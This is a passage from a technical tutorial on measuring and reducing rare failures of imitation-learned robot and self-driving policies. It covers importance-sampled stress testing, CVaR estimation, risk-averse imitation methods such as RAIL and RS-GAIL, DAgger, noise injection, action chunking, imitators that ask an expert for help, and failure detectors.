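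### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested two driving policies in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. One, trained by imitation, used laser range measurements, and the other also used camera images. Each policy drove about 2 km of simulated California highway with five other cars. The measure of danger was the shortest time to collision during the run.

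One study used the cross-entropy method, which simulates thousands of traffic situations, keeps the most dangerous 1%, makes similar traffic more likely in the next round, and repeats. The resulting traffic boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous situations became two to 20 times as common.

The reduction in runs was smaller than that suggests. For the laser-based policy, O'Kelly and colleagues compared 100,000 weighted runs with 100,000 plain ones, but finding the right traffic had already taken 500,000 runs. The weighted estimates may also have been too low. For the camera-based policy, they were below the plain estimates at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, the weighted estimate was 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 and the plain one was 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The gap could be due to chance or to a type of crash that the weighted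 sampling neglected.

Later work found gaps of this kind in the cross-entropy method. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared it with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The paper gave each method a coverage score, which reflects how many of the failures found by plain simulation have a generated failure nearby. The diffusion model scored 0.43 and the cross-entropy method 0.24, so both left much of the failure space uncovered.

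Diffusion models can also miss some kinds of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a model to generate collisions at an intersection. Collisions with cars from the north were by far the most common and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed collisions with cars from other directions. Training a separate model for each direction fixed this.

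Long runs can also make the estimate unreliable. If the evaluator changes the traffic at every step, a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose the steps are independent and the square of each step's weight averages 1.1. After 100 steps, the square of the run's weight averages nearly 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that, for this reason, importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic.

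In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by training a network to choose when one nearby car makes a dangerous maneuver, while all the other cars drive normally. For training, they discarded the steps when no crash was near, which were more than 99% of the total.

In their basic setup, each test had a car drive 400 meters on a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The weighted estimate agreed with the one from 234 million plain tests. But in a variant where the network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, yet the final estimate was too low. A search can therefore find crashes more often and still miss important ones.

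### A list of failures and a failure rate

Many searches aim only to find failures. Adaptive stress testing, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose disturbances, such as errors in a car's perception. The adversary is rewarded for finding the most likely failure (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based method found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain simulation had found none. The diffusion-based method took more computation but found more likely and more varied failures.

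Similar searches now target vision-language-action models, which learn mainly from demonstrations. *RedVLA* (2026) covers physical hazards. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses quality-diversity search, which looks for a strong example in each of many categories instead of one worst case.

A list of failures helps an engineer repair a policy, but its length is a poor measure of how often the policy fails. A search might find 500 ways to make the clone drop a vial, all slight variations on a single case with a wet vial. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, therefore groups similar failures and removes duplicates before counting them. O'Kelly and colleagues also object that searching for any crash at all does not account for how likely the crash is.

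Test runs must be weighted to estimate the failure rate under normal conditions, because the tests make failures more common. In Feng and colleagues' altered traffic, the test car crashed in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times its rate in normal simulated traffic.

A list of failures found by searching can still give a minimum failure rate. If the clone always drops vials with a particular crack, and one vial in 50,000 has that crack, the clone's failure rate is at least one in 50,000. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a maximum, because the limits for runs without a failure assume that the evaluator drew the runs from normal use, and in a search the evaluator deliberately chooses them some other way.

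### Tail-influence sampling

Some evaluators want to know CVaR instead of a failure rate. In September 2026, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, proposed a way to estimate CVaR from a fixed budget. It works when the evaluator can start a simulator in any chosen state, with any chosen action, and observe the next step. Each such observation is a query. The method decides how many queries to spend on each state-action pair:

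1. Query all pairs equally a few times, and fit a rough model of what follows each one.
2. Use the model to calculate how strongly the random outcomes of each pair affect the CVaR estimate. The spread of this effect is the pair's tail influence, σ.
3. Spend most of the remaining queries in proportion to σ, and divide a small share equally in case the model is wrong.
4. Calculate CVaR from the new queries.

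A pair with influence σ that receives n queries adds about σ²/n to the variance of the estimate. Suppose two pairs have influences of 1 and 3 and the evaluator has 100 queries. An equal split gives a variance of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, while a split of 25 and 75 gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. A state that the policy visits constantly may need few queries if its outcomes are predictable or never affect the worst runs.

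On CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff edge, the method's mean squared error for the worst tenth of runs was 76% lower than that from simulating complete runs with the same total number of steps, and 41% lower than that from choosing queries according to how often the policy visited each pair.

The experiments with language models were less straightforward. In one experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed its answer several times. The state consisted of its latest answer and its confidence, so the evaluator could query each of 91 possible prompts directly. With six calls per run, the basic method did worse than equal allocation for two of six language models, because the first round of queries had missed rare bad outcomes.

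Bourigault and colleagues therefore added an "anchored" version, which averages the allocation with one based on visits. Its mean squared error was 6% to 9% of equal allocation's, and it was the most accurate method for five of the six models. In six-call reviews of financial calculations by the model Phi-4-mini, its error was 29% to 64% of the error from complete runs. But in three-call reviews by Qwen3-4B, whose answers hardly varied, complete runs were more accurate. These experiments used stored response distributions, so they measure statistical accuracy, not the cost of running the models.

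There is also a case where targeting the tail adds nothing over targeting the mean. Suppose every run either has the lowest possible cost, c, or is worse, and the worse runs make up less than the share q. The worst share then contains all of them plus some runs at cost c, so

CVaR(q) = (E[Z] − (1 − q)·c)/q

For the original vial clone and the worst tenth, this gives (18.991 − 0.9 × 9)/0.1 = 108.91, as before. Only the mean can change in this formula, so the best allocation for estimating the mean is also the best for CVaR. The financial reviews were close to this case, and on them the anchored version was never clearly better than an equivalent method based on the mean and was clearly worse in 15 of 16 settings. But on the multiple-choice questions, it was clearly better in 23 of 24 settings when the score heavily penalized confident mistakes.

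The evaluator can use the first round of queries to compare the two allocations and find out which case applies before using the rest of the budget. The method also needs a fixed, fairly small set of states, so it can't be applied directly to a robot that acts on camera images, which has far too many.

### The simulator's own error

Some differences between a simulated robot and the real one are easy to correct. If 3% of vials are wet in normal use instead of 1%, the evaluator can change the weight of each wet run from 0.02 to 0.06, which triples the estimated failure rate without any new runs. An evaluator who is unsure of the frequency can report estimates for a range of frequencies.

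Frequencies are harder to check when they describe human behavior. O'Kelly and colleagues modeled the surrounding drivers with GAIL, trained on recorded highway traffic. If these imitation drivers swerve or brake dangerously more often than people do, the estimated crash rate will be wrong even if the test car is simulated perfectly. The 2017 results for simulated robots make that a reasonable worry. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the rate depends on the traffic model, but point out that the search can find dangerous situations even if the model is inaccurate.

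People may also react to the robot itself, and old traffic records contain no such reactions. He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst reasonable behavior, within limits set by laws and expert knowledge. This gives a cautious bound instead of an estimate of the actual rate.

New weights can't correct errors in the simulator's physics. If the simulated gripper holds wet glass too well, the failures are missing from the data. But the evaluator can test the grip on wet vials with the real robot. In 100 real trips with wet vials, the clone would drop about ten, which gives its drop rate with a relative standard error of 30%. Normal use would take about 10,000 trips to include 100 wet vials. Multiplying the measured drop rate by the share of wet vials in the laboratory's records gives the failure rate from this cause.

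Feng and colleagues did something similar with a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Their estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. This setup replaces the simulated car with a real one, but any error in the virtual traffic remains.

A search can also return misleading failures when its measure of danger is poor. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to collision from the center of the car. By that measure, sideswipes looked worse than head-on or rear-end collisions, so the runs ranked most dangerous included many sideswipes. An evaluator should look at the failures a search finds before using them to rank policies.

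### Running the same search on the expert

If the search looks only for the clone's weaknesses, the comparison will tend to favor the expert. Suppose the clone drops wet vials and the expert drops vials with loose labels. A test full of wet vials will find many of the clone's failures and few of the expert's, so the expert's estimated failure rate will usually be too low. When the expert is a program, the evaluator can avoid this as follows:

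1. Use the same simulator, cost limit and number of search runs for both policies.
2. Search for each policy's failures separately, which gives two sets of test probabilities.
3. Draw half of the test situations from each set, and run both policies in all of them.
4. Calculate every weight from the combined test probabilities, whichever set the situation came from.

Each situation then has at most twice the weight it would have in a test designed for either policy alone, which limits the loss of precision for both.

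A second search may not always be necessary. Feng and colleagues trained traffic against one vehicle model, then used it without adjustment to test another. They still got an accurate estimate, about 1,000 times faster than with plain testing. But the two vehicle models may have had similar weaknesses, which is harder to assume of a clone and a person.

A human expert has no early checkpoints to learn from and can't make thousands of runs, but a targeted test is still possible. Suppose the expert is a technician who drops 1% of wet vials, which would account for their one breakage in 10,000 trips. If the technician and the clone each carried about 92 wet vials, they would break roughly as many as in the 9,200 ordinary trips each that a plain comparison needs. That test covers only wet vials, which the evaluator chose because the clone drops them. The technician's accident records could supply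 a second set of cases, chosen because people find them hard.

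## Reducing the worst runs in training and in operation

An engineer who knows that the clone drops wet vials can record more demonstrations with wet vials. That doesn't work for a failure nobody has found yet, so researchers have also looked for ways to make bad runs rarer in general. The 2017 paper that made the claim about heavy tails also proposed one of the first.

### Adding the tail to GAIL's objective

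Santara and colleagues called their method RAIL, for risk-averse imitation learning. It adds one term to the quantity that GAIL's two networks compete over:

J = −H(π) + E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] + λ·CVaR(q)

The policy changes to make J smaller, and the classifier D changes to make it larger.

- H(π) is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions. Subtracting it gives the policy a reason to stay somewhat random.
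- D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The policy lowers the average of log D by producing pairs that look like the expert's.
- The expert term depends only on the classifier. It keeps the classifier from attributing every pair to the learner.
- The CVaR term is new. The program adds up a score based on D over each of the learner's runs, treats the total as the run's cost, and averages the worst tenth of these totals.

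Setting the weight λ to zero gives GAIL. After a coarse search, Santara and colleagues chose a λ of 0.25 for Reacher and Walker, 0.5 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 0.75 for Humanoid.

CVaR gives each run in the worst tenth a weight of 10. If both terms use log D as the score, a λ of 0.5 raises such a run's total weight in J from 1 to 6. An improvement in one of these runs then lowers J six times as much as the same improvement in an ordinary run.

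Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its runs.
2. Score the runs with the classifier, and estimate CVaR from the minimization formula with the current trial cut-off ν.
3. Adjust the classifier to raise J.
4. Adjust the policy to lower J, with a limit on how far its action probabilities can move in one update.
5. Raise ν if more than a tenth of the runs cost more than ν, and lower it if fewer do.

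In step 4, only runs whose cost exceeds ν contribute to the CVaR part of the update, which makes their actions less likely in proportion to the excess. In a batch of 100 runs, only about ten contribute, so this part of the update is much noisier than the rest.

The trained policies had these CVaRs for the worst tenth, measured with the expert's true cost function:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Reduction from GAIL to RAIL |
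|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 | 3,342 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 | 2,380 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 | 725 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 | 581 |
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.8 |

RAIL improved on GAIL in all five tasks and had a better CVaR than the expert in three, though each CVaR again averages only the worst five of 50 runs. The mean cost fell almost as fast during training with RAIL as with GAIL.

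On Hopper, the expert's worst five runs together earned about 5,400 less than five runs at its 10th percentile would have. A single fall could account for at most about 3,750 of that, so at least two of the expert's runs went badly. RAIL had no such run. If only two runs went badly and both policies were equally likely to fall, there would be a one in four chance that both falls were the expert's, so this is weak evidence that RAIL is safer than its expert.

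RAIL's effect is clearer on Humanoid. The worst tenth of GAIL's runs earned rewards of 2,641 or less. For RAIL, that cutoff was 9,252, and the runs below it averaged 4,640. RAIL eliminated most of the common failures but still had a few very bad runs, as did the expert.

RAIL also had an advantage in tuning, because Santara and colleagues searched for a good λ on each task but kept the published settings for GAIL. If they chose λ using the scores they reported, the table somewhat overstates RAIL's benefit.

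### Matching the expert's risk

RAIL lowers the learner's CVaR without taking the expert's CVaR into account. Lacotte and colleagues instead designed RS-GAIL (risk-sensitive GAIL) to minimize the learner's average cost while keeping its CVaR no higher than the expert's. Since the true cost function is unknown, the classifier is trained to find a score on which the learner compares badly with the expert. RS-GAIL compares the two policies using a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR for both, while RAIL uses this sum for the learner but only the mean for the expert.

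Suppose one vial in 100 arrives cracked and breaks no matter who carries it. A perfect copy of the expert has the same risk as the expert, so RS-GAIL would leave it unchanged. RAIL would still penalize the copy for the cracked vials. That penalty helps if a better grip could save them, but otherwise it may push the learner away from good behavior without preventing any breaks.

RS-GAIL has to estimate the tail of the expert's cost distribution from the demonstrations. Lacotte and colleagues used the worst 30% of 100 expert runs, which gave them 30 runs for the estimate. On average, 100 runs would include only 0.1 from the worst thousandth. If whoever collected the demonstrations had discarded the failures, the target would also be stricter than the expert's actual performance.

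Lacotte and colleagues also report an apparent mistake in RAIL's mathematics. Improving the classifier requires calculating how the CVaR term changes with the classifier's output for each state-action pair. The published derivation instead gives one number for the whole run, (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ), where L is the run's length. With γ = 0.99, this is almost exactly 100 for every run of 1,000 steps, whatever happened in it. Lacotte and colleagues corrected the formula in their own version of RAIL. The mistake doesn't by itself invalidate the 2017 results, because the original code may not have followed the formula.

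In their noisier versions of the tasks, they measured these CVaRs for the worst 30% of runs, averaged over the last 100 policies from each of ten training runs:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
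| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL had the best CVaR of the three learners on every task, but its lead over RAIL was clear only on CartPole. CVaR minus the mean on CartPole was 187 for GAIL, 152 for RAIL and 111 for RS-GAIL, so the tail itself was lighter with RAIL and RS-GAIL, though the expert's figure was only 39. On Pendulum, RAIL was no better than GAIL in the tail and clearly worse on average.

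Lacotte and colleagues write that RS-GAIL performed best on the risk-sensitive measures. In their Hopper table, however, RAIL did slightly better on the measure they consider most important, the weighted sum of mean and CVaR, with −5,895 against −5,882 for RS-GAIL, though the difference is far smaller than the margins of error.

"Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" also tests a version of RS-GAIL based on Wasserstein distance. On CartPole, its CVaR was −59 (lower is better), which is better than the −30 of the Wasserstein version of GAIL but still much worse than ordinary GAIL's −109. The paper suggests that the networks may have been too small for this version, which limits the size of their weights.

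### When the cost is learned

During training, RAIL and RS-GAIL both reduce the tail of a learned score that measures how unlike the expert the learner looks. Their shared weakness is that this score does not include costs such as the price of a vial.

The score log D approaches its upper limit of zero as the classifier becomes certain that a pair came from the learner, so an odd but harmless grip and a broken vial can receive nearly the same penalty. If the score counts as a positive cost at every step, the learner can also avoid the cost of the remaining steps by breaking the vial at step 20, which ends the run.

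A catastrophe that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the training runs may carry no penalty, because the classifier has no example to learn from. Even failures that do occur can be scarce. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 training runs per round, so a policy that breaks a vial in one of every 1,000 runs would get through about nine in ten rounds without a breakage.

An engineer can add a large, explicit cost for a broken vial, and probably should when training takes place in a simulator, but this method covers only the disasters the engineer listed in advance.

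### Remembering the reward so far

When an engineer can write down the whole reward function, a learner can try to match the expert's distribution of total reward directly. Lazzati and Metelli developed two methods for this, RS-BC and RS-KT. Both give the policy one extra input, the reward it has collected so far in the run.

RS-BC (risk-sensitive behavior cloning) counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of state, step and reward collected so far. It then chooses actions with the same frequencies. In the vaccine example, the expert always takes the warm corridor on the second leg if the vaccine has not yet been exposed to heat, and never does if it has been exposed for ten minutes. A clone that tracks the exposure so far learns both rules, so its cost is 10 in every run, like the expert's.

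The only information about the past that the clone needs is its accumulated reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the clone averages the expert's choices over all histories with the same accumulated reward, its total reward has exactly the same distribution as the expert's.

In some tasks, however, every history has a different total reward, so the table of counts would need a row for each history. RS-BC therefore rounds the reward at each step to a multiple of θ. Over H steps, rounding adds at most Hθ to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run has 500 steps, a θ of 0.002 keeps this error to at most 1, but the table must then allow for about 250,000 possible totals in every state.

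If the demonstrations don't include the expert reaching a particular state with a particular accumulated reward, the RS-BC clone chooses among all actions there with equal probability. This default is reasonable in a proof but would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

RS-KT, for known transitions, requires a complete model of how the world responds to actions. It adds up the rewards in each demonstration to estimate the expert's distribution of total rewards, then solves a linear program (an optimization problem with linear equations and limits) to find the policy whose distribution comes closest. The policy could match the expert's risk while taking different actions, because RS-KT doesn't copy the expert's individual actions.

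The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The proven bound for RS-BC grows with both, and it scales with 1/ε³ rather than the 1/ε² of RS-KT. Going from the worst tenth of runs to the worst thousandth with the same guaranteed error in CVaR would therefore take about a million times as many demonstrations for RS-BC, compared with 10,000 times as many for RS-KT.

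In simulation, Lazzati and Metelli measured the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's total rewards. These are the results with 10,000 demonstrations:

| Setting | Ordinary behavior cloning | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with memory, θ = 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Expert with memory, θ = 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| Expert without memory | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 300 states, expert with memory | 0.174 | 0.166 | At most 0.016 |

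The first three rows are for problems with two states and two actions. Coarse rounding made RS-KT worse than ordinary cloning. For an expert without memory, the extra input only slowed learning. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC hardly improved after its first 20 demonstrations. The RS-KT figure in that row is a bound, because Lazzati and Metelli avoided solving the large linear program and measured only the error in its target.

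These distances cover the whole distribution, so they don't measure how well either method matched the worst runs. Both methods are also designed to copy the expert's tail, including any catastrophic runs. When the reward is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations is enough if the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, but they have no practical algorithm for the general case.

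### Corrections from the expert

A robot that acts on camera images has far too many states for a table of counts, so engineers usually try to stop small errors from growing instead.

In DAgger (dataset aggregation), Ross and colleagues' method for this, the engineer lets the learner run, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data, and retrains. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learner drifts into. With that coverage, the extra cost grows in proportion to the run length rather than to its square, provided that the expert can recover quickly.

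In the driving experiment by Yadav and colleagues, similar training cut the off-road rate by 67%. This is a failure rate rather than an average score, but the failures were common, at several percent.

DAgger helps less with rare events that the learner doesn't cause. Suppose someone bumps the laboratory bench in one of 10,000 runs, and the engineer does ten rounds of 240 runs each. The data have only a 21% chance of including a bump, so the engineer should bump the bench on purpose. The early rounds should also use salt water in the vials, because the policy carrying them is unfinished.

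### Noise during demonstration

The expert can also demonstrate recoveries without waiting for the learner to make mistakes. In noise injection, the robot adds small random changes to the expert's commands while recording the actions the expert intended. The expert corrects the resulting deviations, and these corrections become training data.

In the earlier gripper example, the demonstrations never left the path, so two systems with opposite reactions looked identical. A single 1 mm push would tell them apart, because the expert corrects by −1.2 mm in system 1 and by 0.95 mm in system 2.

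Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that training on a mix of ordinary and noisy demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even if the system is unstable without the expert. When half the demonstrations are noisy, the clone's error over a run of length T is at most a constant times T times its action error on the mixed data. The proof assumes that the system and the policies are smooth and that the expert can correct small deviations. The smoothness assumption fails when, for example, a vial touches the edge of a rack.

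On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to the expert's actions, which range from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the expert's intended actions improved, while clones trained on the noisy actions performed disastrously. Demonstrations without noise are also important, because noise shifts the whole run away from its usual path. For some experts, a clone trained only on noisy runs keeps an error that more data won't remove.

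On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in a single round. On Humanoid, DAgger could do worse than noise injection, because its early policies performed so poorly that the clone learned little from the states they visited.

The experiments measure average performance, and the theory is also mainly about averages. Zhang and colleagues cap the error at each step at 1, so a disastrous run of T steps adds at most T to the total. A sharper version of their bound gives more information about the tail because it separates ordinary action errors from large ones. The term for ordinary errors doesn't grow with the length of the run. The term for large errors is T times the sum of their probabilities. If ε is the average probability of a large error per step, this second term is about εT², the same form as Ross and Bagnell's bound. Noise injection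 can reduce the small errors and still leave the rare large ones as dangerous as before.

### Committing to several actions

In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new observation. This can help when the system is stable without feedback, because deviations then shrink between observations, whereas a cloned policy that has learned the wrong reaction makes them worse each time it reacts.

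In a simplified example, each new decision triples the gripper's deviation, which otherwise shrinks by 10% per step. If the clone decides at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 each time. If it decides every 20 steps, each 20-step chunk multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.36, so the deviation fades. It fades with any chunk length of at least 11 steps.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the clone's error over a run is at most a constant times its action error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

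In a difficult simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, using 100 demonstrations, success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action didn't have the same effect. A low-level controller made the system in this task stable by tracking the positions that the policy output. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

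The measure was again the success rate, which could rise while the tail gets heavier. Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second and commits to 25 at a time. If someone knocks the vial loose at the start of a chunk, the robot won't react for half a second, and by then the vial can fall 1.2 meters. Chunking may prevent many ordinary failures but make the response to rare disturbances worse. A test of whether chunking makes the tail lighter should include such disturbances.

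### Reinforcement learning after imitation

An engineer can also continue training the clone by trial and error, using an explicit cost function. The robot can then discover recoveries that the expert never showed, and it can fail less often than the expert.

Rare failures make learning from practice slow. Suppose a change to the vial clone lowers the cost of every trip by 1 but doubles breakages from one to two per 1,000 trips. If a broken vial costs 10,000, the change raises the average cost by about 9. But if each update uses 100 trips, 82% of the batches with the new behavior contain no breakage, and in those the change looks like an improvement. The occasional batch with a breakage produces a large update in the opposite direction. The updates are correct on average, but it takes many trips to estimate that average reliably. Minimizing CVaR doesn't help when a batch contains no failures,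 so the engineer needs to make wet vials more common in training and weight the results to correct for the change in frequency.

RS-GAIL has a similar two-stage design but uses a learned cost. Lacotte and colleagues first trained it with 100 rounds of GAIL, because a policy trained with the risk term from the start can get stuck in a poor solution. Its CVaR on CartPole was better, but the tail measured there was the worst 30% of trajectories.

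### An imitator that asks for help

With all of these methods, the trained policy acts alone. Another approach lets the policy return control to the expert when its prediction of the expert's action is uncertain.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies this in a very general setting. The imitator starts untrained and learns while it works. The world never resets, so if the imitator breaks a vial, the vial stays broken. The demonstrator may act partly at random, and its actions may depend on everything that has happened so far.

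The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a starting probability, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it considers a model only if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely, including the model itself. A smaller α includes more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

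For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The probability left over is its chance of asking the demonstrator:

| | Go left | Go right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The imitator asks the demonstrator because the two models give different probabilities for each direction. Randomness in the demonstrator's choices isn't enough to make it ask. If both models gave each direction a probability of 0.5, the imitator would pick one at random and never ask.

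This rule limits how much more likely any action can become. Let d be the demonstrator's true probability of going left, and θ the imitator's chance of asking. If the true model is among those considered, the imitator goes left by itself with probability at most d. If it asks, the demonstrator goes left with probability d. The total is therefore at most

d + θ·d = (1 + θ)·d

Multiplying these factors over many steps gives at most e raised to the sum of the asking probabilities. Over a period in which those probabilities never add up to more than 2, no sequence of events is more than e², or 7.4, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. A one-in-a-million accident stays below 7.4 in a million. This is the kind of bound on the ratio that ordinary behavior cloning lacks. (The calculation assumes that the demonstrator doesn't care who took the earlier actions.)

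Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that the imitator causes any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting. The bound applies only under a condition that holds with high probability, not with certainty. They also prove that the chance of the imitator asking the demonstrator for help shrinks toward zero, which matters because an imitator that always asked would be safe but useless.

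The central assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is on the imitator's list. The list may be infinite as long as its members can be numbered, so in theory it can contain every computer program, but updating a probability for each one is infeasible in practice. α should also be a few orders of magnitude smaller than the true policy's starting probability, which the engineer can only estimate.

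Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 repetitions, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. These results are still consistent with losing a client in up to 14% of repetitions. With 487 questions, the simple calculation above is far too weak for the whole learning period, though it can apply to later stretches with few questions.

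### Asking for help with vision-language-action models

Large robot policies can't keep a probability for every possible expert, so they need a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how far the robot's next action is from the expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds a threshold, the expert chooses the action.

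Liu and colleagues' robot also looks up similar demonstrations before it acts, and these can mislead it. They therefore included demonstrations of the wrong task or with a different goal in the predictor's training, so that it would learn when demonstrations lead to bad actions.

They prove a bound on the failure rate with this structure:

failure rate ≤ expert's failure rate + A·(predicted error while acting alone) + B·(error of the predictor) + a small technical term

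The first term covers the expert's own mistakes, which asking can't fix. The predicted error is small if the robot acts alone only when the predictor estimates that its action is nearly right. The predictor's error covers cases in which that estimate is wrong. But this last error is averaged over runs, so it can be low even if the predictor is badly overconfident in one run out of 1,000. Only a very tight bound could rule out such a run.

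Liu and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Model | Success without help | Success with help | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The timing of the questions affected the success rate. With π₀-FAST, asking equally often but at random moments gave 65.5%. Asking when the model's action probabilities were spread out gave 70.2%, but with more questions. Adding the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations also raised success over several rounds and reduced the number of questions.

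These are average success rates, and they are far below what a dangerous task would require. Even with the expert making almost half of the decisions, π₀-FAST failed in 28% of runs. The expert was also a trained policy, so it may have caused some of those failures.

To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run the robot on a set of test tasks with each candidate and count the failures. They keep the candidates that pass a statistical test for keeping the failure rate below a chosen limit, then pick the one that makes the robot ask for help least often. In principle the method also works for rare failures, but it needs far more runs. To compare 20 thresholds with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an engineer would need about 6,000 runs without a failure for each threshold, or 120,000 in all. The engineer also has to repeat the test with fresh tasks whenever new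 corrections are added to the robot's memory, because they change how it acts.

### Detecting a failure in time

A detector that only raises an alarm is simpler than an imitator that asks for each uncertain action. Suppose the vial clone would fail once in 1,000 trips, and a detector catches 90% of these failures early enough to prevent them. The missed 10% leave a failure rate of

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

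That is a tenfold improvement and makes the clone as good as its expert. To meet the single robot's limit of one in 36,500, the detector could miss at most 2.7% of failures. The fleet's limit of one in 36.5 million would lower that to about 0.0027%.

The tenfold figure holds only if every alarm leads to a rescue. If a technician has to respond and does the wrong thing one time in ten, 19% of the failures still happen, and the failure rate is about one in 5,300. An alarm that sounds after the vial has left the gripper shouldn't count as a detection.

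Laboratories also need many failures to measure a detection rate. If a detector catches 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 72%. At that rate, the clone would still fail about once in 3,500 trips. The 20 test failures may also be easier to detect than the failures that matter. A detector that uses the policy's own internal signals, as Liu and colleagues' predictor does, may miss the failures in which the policy misreads the scene with full confidence.

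When failures are rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones. If the detector also stops 5% of good trips, 1,000 trips produce about 50 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. A technician who gets five false alarms a day and a real one every eleven days may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

Each of those alarms also stops the robot, and stopping isn't safe in every task. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane caused a crash behind it.

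Suppose an alarm leaves the vaccine robot waiting in the warm corridor, and 1% of stops last long enough to spoil the vaccine. With the same detector and an original failure rate of one in 1,000, the stops spoil about five vaccines in 10,000 trips, and the detector misses one failure. That makes about six losses, compared with ten without the detector, so the detector still helps. If 2% of stops spoil the vaccine, the total rises to about eleven, and the laboratory would do better to switch the detector off or have the robot finish the leg before it waits.
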